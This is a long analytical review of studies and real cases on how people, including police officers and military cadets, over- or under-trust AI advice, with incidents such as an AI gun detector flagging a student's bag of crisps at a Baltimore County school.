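Knowing something about AI could help people judge when to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

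They changed it in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The comparable figure for the drone task is about 30 percent, the share of identifications that people changed over all the trials in Holbrook's first experiment. The 58 percent figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They suggest that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot use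 it more appropriately.

The curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean less automation bias or more algorithm aversion, which is relying on a machine less than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for less automation bias. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

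Few participants were at the top of the scale, however, and only 25 of the 9,016 fully answered both quiz questions about AI. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's backgrounds rather than assigning them, so some other difference between experts and beginners could explain the curve. The result gives police departments a reason to be wary of short introductory courses that leave officers familiar with AI but unaware of how it fails, though the study didn't test any training.

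Skill at the task had an effect of similar size. When an AI advised them, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Participants switched most often for a human analyst with "extensive testing and training", and favoured the AI only when the adviser was still in testing.

### West Point cadets and the public

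In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison uses the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

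The cadets made fewer than half as many errors of commission as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. Other explanations are plausible. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice. Five practice rounds are too few for a statistical adjustment to fully remove this difference in skill.

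Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 versus 4.6 percent), while the public switched about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers. If police officers respond as the cadets did, accurate information about a detector's testing could help them decide how much to trust it.

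Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, about 519 easier rounds should have included advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who keeps a correct answer has not rejected correct advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

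The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for police, because a detector that runs throughout a shift would be silent most of the time, and an officer who had come to depend on it might stop looking for weapons.

### Friend or foe in combat

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, their participants were cadets, who are still students, and they judged pictures of aircraft in an online survey. Soldiers who identify targets under fire fear for their lives and may have to act within seconds.

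Real cases of mistaken identification show what can happen under those conditions, though not how often. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. This is consistent with strong automation bias, but bias was not the only cause. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in units that customarily favoured the automatic settings.

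The opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct output, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own judgment. People who expect an attack may believe a machine's warning but dismiss its output when it indicates no threat. Police officers may similarly discount advice that conflicts with what they expect. Both cases are known because they ended in disaster, so they can't show which error is more common.

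### What makes deference more likely

Doubt about one's own judgement has the most consistent support as an explanation for deference. It predicted reversals in both drone experiments, and people who had done badly during practice switched more often in the aircraft task. An officer is therefore most likely to defer when darkness, distance or a car door makes the suspect's hands hard to see. A camera with the same view is likely to be unreliable in those conditions too, so officers may defer most when the advice is most likely to be wrong.

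Automation bias also depends on the form of the advice. In a 2010 review summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping the user analyse the situation. It also increases when the system doesn't show how confident it is in each case. An earpiece that gave an officer only the instruction "shoot" or "hold fire" would have both faults.

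Time pressure may make deference more harmful without making it more frequent. In the pathology study, experts followed wrong advice about as often when they had to hurry, but their resulting estimates were further from the truth. An officer's decision to fire can't be wrong by degrees in this way, so it is hard to predict how time pressure would affect police. Hurrying does leave officers less time to look again, which could reveal that a warning is false.

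Experience offers only partial protection against automation bias. Wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms, although the least experienced seemed to follow it most. Experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones. Experience may help an officer recognise a bad recommendation, but it may also make them more comfortable relying on a system that has usually worked.

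None of the experiments described here gave serving police officers live advice from a machine on whether to use force. Taylor's dispatch experiment came closest, but its officers heard from a dispatcher rather than a machine, and they heard the message before they had formed a judgement it could contradict. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with police and military samples and more realistic tasks.

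## When advice is ignored or followed only if it agrees

Officers can also rely on a machine too little. Suppose a detector correctly reports "phone in hand" while an officer aims at a man who seems to be armed. The officer may not notice the message while watching the man's hands. An officer who does notice it may distrust the detector, perhaps because it was wrong twice last week. Or the officer may usually accept its reports but dismiss this one because it contradicts what they think they see. In each case, the officer could shoot the man by mistake.

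Distrust of an algorithm counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm deserves more trust than it gets. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that people may prefer human judgement even when they know of evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Selective reliance means accepting advice that matches one's own view and discounting advice that doesn't.

Officers who follow the AI's advice only when it agrees with them do what they would have done anyway. This selective reliance can still do harm, because when an officer and the AI make the same mistake, the officer has less reason to look again.

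Some evidence of this comes from medicine. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. The professionals had already made those errors, so the AI didn't necessarily cause them, but it failed to correct them.

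### The Dutch police experiment

The most direct evidence on selective reliance in policing comes from *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), a survey of 124 Dutch police officers with street-level experience. Each officer read up to three scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a crime, and chose one of two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

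In one scenario, two men who had robbed a cash machine drove off in a fast car, and the AI recommended one of two locations at random. Officers interviewed beforehand said that such robbers almost always take the motorway, so the researchers expected the location near the motorway to match officers' professional judgement and the other to conflict with it. The AI also gave roughly half the officers a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effects of agreement and explanation separately.

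Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7, with averages of about 5.3 for matching advice and 4.9 for conflicting advice. Agreement raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of the usual spread between ratings. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so their effect is unclear and could be as large as the estimated effect of agreement.

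Officers' trust in AI advice that conflicted with their own judgment still scored above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". Trust was also only modestly linked to what officers did. By a calculation from one of the article's models, a fall in trust from 5.3 to 4.9 would reduce the share of officers following the advice from about 59 to 57 percent.

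Chance differences between the groups may also have widened the gap in trust. Among officers who received no explanation, those given matching advice trusted technology in general more than those given conflicting advice (5.6 versus 5.0). The researchers consider this difference too small to matter, but it is larger than the effect they report. Among officers who received explanations, the matching and conflicting groups had nearly equal general trust in technology, and their trust in the advice differed by only 0.27.

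The article leaves out a group of officers who received no recommendation, but an earlier master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), includes them. The comparison matters because officers would often choose the matching location without advice. Across the three scenarios, matching advice made them significantly more likely to choose it, while conflicting advice had no significant effect, which is consistent with selective reliance.

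The separate scenarios are less consistent. After a burglary near the German border, officers without advice split evenly between the two locations, so they had no shared judgement for the advice to match. After a stabbing, only 8 percent of officers without advice chose the conflicting location, but significantly more did when the AI recommended it without an explanation. Selten sees this as a sign of automation bias. He puts the increase at 84 percent, but that would raise the share only from 8 to 15 percent, or one or two more officers in groups of about 24. The figure probably measures something else, so the size of the effect is unclear.

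### Protection against the machine's errors, but not the officer's

Selten and colleagues see a benefit and a danger in these results. Officers who weigh advice against their own experience can reject a machine's mistake, but only if it conflicts with what they already believe. If an officer wrongly suspects a man because of a stereotype, and the machine has learned the same stereotype from past police records, its advice will seem to confirm the suspicion. Advice from a machine free of that bias would contradict the suspicion, but the officer might discount it and leave the error uncorrected.

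The experiment didn't measure either effect directly, because neither location was known to be right. It also can't show that officers discounted conflicting advice too much. Suppose an officer is 80 percent sure that a robber will take the motorway, and a machine choosing between the same two routes is right 75 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the earlier formula gives the machine about a 43 percent chance of being right when they disagree. When they agree, the chance that both are right is about 92 percent. The officer has good reason to trust matching advice more, and to stick with the motorway when the machine disagrees, but the disagreement should lower the officer's confidence from 80 percent to about 57.

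A change in confidence matters more for decisions about force than for choosing a roadblock. An officer who is 57 percent sure that a man has a gun may still believe he has one, but has more reason to take cover and look again than an officer who is 80 percent sure. An experiment that records only the final choice would miss that change.

### The Australian Army study

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested how 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Participants imagined operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and could click a mouse to fire.

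In one set of clips, a person carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin. In the other, a person carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. The rules allowed participants to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels on the objects, like those produced by Athena AI, a military image-recognition program. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

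The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw themselves and gave the labels little weight. The researchers point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both tend to assume that soldiers will take its output into account, which may not always be true.

The published estimates suggest that participants often made the wrong decision. If the analysis used a standard logistic model, they made the right decision in about 93 percent of the clearer clips with a rifle but only 29 percent of those with a camera, which would mean they shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes if participants had used it.

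The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the clearer camera clips, correct labels could have raised or lowered the 29 percent by eight or nine points without producing a significant result. In the other set of clips, participants were correct about 87 percent of the time or more with either object, which left less room for improvement.

The labels may also have had an effect that the analysis couldn't detect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that systems that recommend an answer can lower the amount of evidence people require without changing their overall accuracy much. If the labels made the Australian participants readier to shoot, they would have made more correct decisions about armed people and more mistakes about unarmed people. These changes could largely cancel out because the models estimated a single effect of labels on correct decisions for both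 kinds of clip.

The study doesn't show why the labels had so little effect. The researchers' warning that the labels could be wrong may have led participants to ignore them altogether, or people may prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar tool. Dobos and colleagues propose both explanations but tested neither, and the results don't distinguish participants who overlooked the labels from those who read and dismissed them. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people often deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it also introduced itself as fallible.

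### Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

A better explanation might persuade officers who reject advice because they can't see the reasons for it. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose an area to patrol. They then saw a mock AI's choice and made a final decision.

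Some participants saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both. The explanations covered factors such as past crime and nearby roads, gave a confidence score and described a similar earlier case.

Retired officers who received the combined explanation averaged 61 on a trust scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other retired officers. But the 12 officers were divided among four groups, with about three in each, so one unusually trusting officer could account for much of the difference. The larger group of lay people found pictures and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but the type of explanation had no detectable effect on their trust.

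None of the explanations improved decisions in either group. The retired officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds, and the lay people in about three. The AI was right in only four rounds, so someone who always followed it would have done no better than the average retired officer.

Participants could have done better, getting six rounds right, if they had followed the notes when these described an officer who knew the area well and followed the AI otherwise. But they learned their score only at the end, so they had little chance to discover this strategy. The study shows that explanations can fail to help people tell good advice from bad, but not that every explanation would fail. An explanation that pointed a police officer to something they could check, such as the screen of a phone, might work better.

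Participants' comments suggest that they used the advice in different ways. Half the retired officers said they reasoned for themselves before considering the AI's choice. One rejected the idea of AI advice altogether because "you cannot train a system to do policing". Twelve lay participants said they followed the AI when its explanation was too hard to understand, so complicated explanations may make some people defer more.

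### Why some people defer and others don't

These results seem to conflict with Holbrook's drone experiments, in which most disagreements led people to reverse their answers. The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Participants | Gave an answer before advice? | What they could compare the advice with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and adults online | Yes | Their memory of a symbol | Frequent reversals after disagreement |
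| Selten and colleagues | Dutch police officers | No | A map and their professional knowledge | More trust in matching advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian cadets and trainee officers | No | The film itself | No detectable effect of labels |

The order of judgement and advice can't explain the difference. Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of order directly and found that wrong advice influenced people more when they saw it before making their own judgement. The Dutch officers and Australian cadets should therefore have been more easily influenced than Holbrook's participants, who answered before seeing the advice, but they seem to have been less easily influenced.

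Being unsure doesn't always make people defer to advice. In the drone experiments, less certain participants were more likely to defer, but Dutch officers who received no advice rated their certainty at only 48 to 54 out of 100, close to the drone participants' average.

Expertise may make people more willing to resist wrong advice. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, military cadets adopted wrong advice less often than members of the public did. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists who rated their expertise highly were more sceptical of AI advice that conflicted with their opinions. Both studies compared existing groups, so neither can show that training caused the difference. Self-rated experts may also be overconfident, and their scepticism could then make them reject correct advice.

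Rosbach and colleagues studied how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated tumour cells in images, half of them against a ten-second countdown. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, but weakened their preference for advice that agreed with estimates they had made alone two weeks earlier.

Even conflicting advice had a substantial influence. Among the wrong estimates that Rosbach and colleagues analysed, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was close to the expert's own and 0.43 when it was further away. The difference may exaggerate selective reliance, because the researchers limited the first group, but not the second, to cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction.

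Rosbach and colleagues cite contrasting research by Ask and Granhag, which found that criminal investigators in a hurry relied more on their existing beliefs than on outside information. The effect of time pressure may therefore depend on the task.

None of the three studies in the table varied the stakes. Greater danger could make officers check advice more carefully, or make them follow it to avoid blame. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, but being accountable for a decision is different from being in danger. How fear for one's own life affects reliance on a machine is still unknown.

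The form of the advice may also matter. Holbrook's robot disagreed with people and then had them answer again, which may have suggested that their first answers were wrong. The Australian labels only named objects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* gives experimental evidence that the form of advice can affect how much evidence people require. No study has compared the robot's challenges with the Australian labels in the same task.

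People may defer more when they have little to compare the advice with, which would explain much of the conflict between the findings. Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory, while the Australians could watch the film and the Dutch officers could draw on what they knew about escape routes. The Dutch stabbing scenario doesn't fit this explanation well, because conflicting advice had its clearest effect there even though officers mostly agreed on the other location. Researchers could test the explanation by giving officers the same advice about the same suspect, but hiding his hands from half of them. If it is right, officers might ignore a correct warning when they can see the suspect clearly, but follow a wrong one when they have only glimpsed him in the dark.

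## Cases where a machine's alert led to armed police action

The volunteers in these experiments judged films, photographs and written scenarios, so nobody got hurt when they trusted a machine too much or too little. Police have also acted on machines' alerts in real encounters, and a few of the encounters that went wrong are documented in detail. The machines in these cases were designed to detect guns, number plates or gunshots. Their alerts gave officers a reason to expect a crime or a danger, but did not advise them on whether to use force.

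### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, the district's gun-detection program, flagged him as possibly armed.

A person at Omnilert saw the image before the school did. The company said the image closely resembled a gun and that staff "verified and forwarded" it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's own check then caught the false alarm. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, says the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that by 7:06 two school safety officials and the police department's school safety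 liaison had reviewed and cancelled it.

Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the response. Only the safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Principals received alerts only for their information. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first responding officer arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

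Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had acted on a cancelled alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and zoomed in. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone screen could make someone overlook the cancellation notice. The principal said she tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

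The four students sued the district, the county, Omnilert and several officials in November 2026. They say the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, which differs from the inspector general's account. Missing the message would be a communication failure, but reading it and calling anyway would look much more like automation bias, because she would have trusted the machine's alert over three people who had checked it. The inspector general's inquiry was independent, but its account relies partly on what the principal told investigators. No court has ruled on the students' claims.

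In both accounts, the picture was passed on without the correction. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels an alert, so a person who sees it later can't tell from it that the alert was cancelled.

The police department already had the correct information. The Baltimore Banner reports that ten of the fifteen people who received the original alert worked there. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, a summary of the students' complaint, adds that the cancellation went to all the original recipients and that the police liaison who helped cancel the alert was a sergeant. It gives the dispatch time as 7:21. The department therefore sent armed officers about fifteen minutes after one of its sergeants had helped establish that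 there was no gun. A dispatcher who could look up the alert's status, or who had called the sergeant, could have stopped the response.

### Did the officers trust the machine too much?

At least six police cars converged on the school, according to the complaint. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. The students say officers searched all four, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they searched one. The officers found the bag of crisps and no weapon.

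Len Kamdang, one of the students' lawyers, says in Kelleher's New York Times report, *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that "human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment" and that all the officers had photos of Allen with the bag. The students allege that the officers didn't look at the picture before drawing their guns. If these claims are true, the officers' conduct fits weak automation bias, a failure to check the machine.

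Other explanations are also possible. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which a principal, a resource officer and a precinct had passed along. By the time it reached them, it may have sounded like a witness's account. Taylor's dispatch experiment showed that a few words about a gun can strongly affect officers even when no machine is involved. Police also commonly draw their guns when they approach someone they believe is armed, so these officers might have done the same after an ordinary 911 call.

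After the search, one officer told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about Omnilert, according to the allegations in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. These remarks don't suggest great faith in the program, though the officers may have become sceptical only when they found no gun. But officers can follow the procedure for a gun call even if they doubt the call, so the drawn guns are weak evidence of what they believed.

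It is also unclear how easily they could have seen the mistake. Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image, and declined to release it. Allen, who says police showed it to him, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. According to the students, the three people who cancelled the alert agreed with him within two minutes, which suggests that a careful look was enough. But Omnilert's reviewer and the principal had also looked at the image, and both passed the alert on.

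Those two are at least as plausible examples of automation bias as the officers, because both studied a picture that a machine had already flagged as possibly showing a gun. But the reviewer may have been following a policy of forwarding anything doubtful. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends people "anything that could be a firearm" because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A reviewer with those instructions would forward many images of harmless objects even without trusting the program.

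Human review did not prevent the error at Kenwood, where people checked the alert twice and the second check was right. Dmitry Sokolowski, who runs the rival company VOLT AI, said his system would never make such an error because a person verifies each incident, according to WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026). He called Kenwood's system more antiquated. VOLT AI's reviewers can replay a few seconds before and after the image, which may help them make fewer mistakes, but replaying footage wouldn't stop a principal from forwarding an alert the reviewers had rejected.

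### How the district and the company responded

Both at first said that the technology had worked. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done what it was supposed to do by signaling an alert so that people could take a look. This describes the software fairly, but it leaves out the phones, messages and calls through which a rejected alert still reached armed officers.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold joint training with the police twice a year. The office also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district agreed to the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police partners that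 November.

In their lawsuit, the students say officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection*). The claim that there were no protocols seems too strong, since the district had a rule about who could call the police, but it is unclear whether staff knew the rule. Investigators heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs.

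Allen's grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That reasoning rules out software designed to use race, but not software that makes more mistakes about some groups, for instance because it handles dark skin poorly in dim light. Testing for that would require comparing false alarms per student across racial groups. The software's design also can't show whether the principal or the officers would have acted differently towards white students.

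By November 2026 Omnilert's tone had changed. It apologised, said the incident should not have happened and insisted that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district still uses the program in all its schools and describes it as one layer of its approach to safety.

A similar alarm followed within three weeks of the first. On November 7, 2025, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, after an alert attributed to Omnilert, while staff moved students to a supervised area. The police found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI.

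### The family in Aurora

On August 2, 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, a Black woman who was out with her six-year-old daughter, her younger sister and two teenage nieces. A plate reader, a camera that compares number plates with lists of wanted vehicles, had matched her plate to a stolen vehicle. The camera had read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number, and Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates.

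Officers drew their guns, made the children lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. The match was wrong because it paired plates with the same number from two different states. In Green v. San Francisco, an earlier case, the plate reader had misread a digit.

The Aurora case is a stronger candidate for automation bias than the Kenwood case. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle and Gilliam's was an SUV, so anyone who compared the record with the vehicle in front of them could have seen the mismatch. But the police offered another explanation, that Gilliam's SUV had itself been reported stolen earlier that year and then recovered. The alert may therefore have seemed to fit what officers could find out about the car. How far that excuses them depends on which records they read before the stop and when they read them.

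The use of force had a separate cause, the police procedure for suspected stolen cars. Vanessa Wilson, the city's police chief, apologised and explained that officers learn to treat these as high-risk stops, with guns drawn and the occupants on the ground. She said officers should have discretion to depart from that procedure. Even a correct match would not have shown that the children in the car were dangerous. A better plate reader would have prevented this stop, but officers would still have been trained to follow the same procedure with a family in a car that really was stolen.

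Local prosecutors declined to charge the officers in January 2021, but called the episode unacceptable and preventable and urged the department to review its policies. The city later agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Gunshot detectors send police to a place rather than to a person or a car. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up loud bangs, software estimates where each came from, and a reviewer decides whether to alert the police. Officers arrive expecting someone with a gun, but they usually have no description of that person.

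Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, about 9 percent. They recorded 1,056 alerts, about 2 percent, as linked to at least one investigatory stop.

The 9 percent figure is not an accuracy rate because, as the company correctly replied, a lack of physical evidence doesn't mean nobody fired. A gunman can drive away, and some guns leave no cartridge cases behind. The company's own claim of 97 percent accuracy could be too high, because it relied on police customers to report errors, and an officer who finds an empty street seldom learns whether the noise was a shot or a firework. The true accuracy rate could lie almost anywhere between 9 and 97 percent.

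The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping or searching people. Officers may learn something about a neighbourhood from its history of alerts, but very little about whether a particular person there has a gun. If many of the alerts were false, the errors would accumulate in that history, and officers would have no single alert to check or cancel.

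In January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert came across a boy with fireworks. An officer heard a bang, fired at the boy and missed. The alert may well have made the officer more likely to take the noise for a gunshot. But a sudden bang close by can also frighten an officer who has heard no alert, so this incident alone can't show how much the alert contributed.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

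Reporters and courts learned about Kenwood and Aurora because police pointed guns at children and the families spoke out. A correct alert that leads to a quiet arrest may get only a line in a police log. If officers hold back because a picture shows a phone, there may be no record that they considered force. News stories therefore heavily overrepresent mistaken alerts, so they can't be used to estimate how often alerts go wrong.

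Agencies and vendors select cases too, usually ones that favor the system. In the joint statement after Kenwood, a county councilman said that officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the statement describes none of them. Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in real settings such as schools.

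Some claims of success would be hard to disprove. Baltimore city's schools found no weapons with their Evolv scanners in one school year and a single BB gun in the next, and an official told CBS News that the scanners seemed to be a deterrent. That may be true, but students may also have brought few weapons before the scanners arrived, or the scanners may have missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in several schools. Misses are usually discovered only when somebody uses the weapon, as at Antioch High School in Nashville, so the figures omit a student who carries an undetected gun all day and goes home.

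Even in complete alert logs, the cases that matter can be hard to find. Lon Engel, another of the students' lawyers, says that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. Fewer than 1 percent of the county's alerts have required police, so at that rate police would be called at most about once every eight school days.

But Kenwood belongs with the other 99 percent. Staff cancelled that alert, so the alert log would show a false alarm that the human check caught, and the police log would show a gun call at which officers found no gun. Only someone who compared the two would learn that a cancelled alert had led police to handcuff four teenagers.

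### Records that would allow a fair estimate

For each alert, an agency would need to keep the image or recording, each reviewer's decision, and the times people received and opened any cancellation. It would also need to record the dispatcher's exact words, whether officers knew a machine had raised the alarm, what force they used, and what the object turned out to be. "Force" should include drawn guns and handcuffs, since nobody fired a shot at Kenwood or in Aurora. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, asks for some of this on its page *Omnilert*, including automatic logging of cancellations in the dispatch system and public reports of errors and outcomes.

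Auditors need a different method to measure misses, because the machine doesn't record the guns it fails to detect. They could review a random sample of unflagged footage, but visible guns are so rare in schools that the sample would have to be enormous. Staged tests with replica guns would be cheaper but less realistic.

To find out whether officers trust machines too much, researchers would also need comparable reports from people. Suppose officers draw their guns after 30% of false machine alerts and 30% of false reports from callers about similar situations. They would then trust the machine no more than they trust a caller. But if the machine added 50 false reports a year, it would still lead to 15 more encounters at gunpoint. A department would miss these encounters if it looked only for automation bias. If it counted only the encounters, it might blame officers for trusting a machine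 when they had treated its alerts like any other report of a gun.

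## Designing advice that officers check before they act

At Kenwood, people kept forwarding a picture of a boy with a bag of crisps after three reviewers had cancelled the alert. Designers of an AI adviser on the use of force can choose who receives its advice, when they receive it and how it is worded. Each choice affects whether officers look again at the suspect or simply follow the advice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, military simulations and online puzzles, so it can suggest what to test in policing but can't reliably predict the results.

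### Whether the officer judges first

Asking officers for their own view before giving them the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors consider an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one. With AI, people usually have to commit to an answer or wait before they see the advice.

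*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of forcing in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants answered before seeing its advice and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

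When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw the advice at once. They picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. People who had no AI got the same questions right 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing groups did no better than the others (57 and 56 percent), probably because they also made less use of good advice.

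Participants found the forcing versions more complex. People who liked and trusted a version more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A police department that chose the system its officers preferred might therefore end up with one whose advice they check less.

Whether officers see advice before or after forming their own judgement matters more under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. The table shows the results for those who received advice on every puzzle. Over-reliance is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

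| Condition | Over-reliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Timer, advice first | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 76% |

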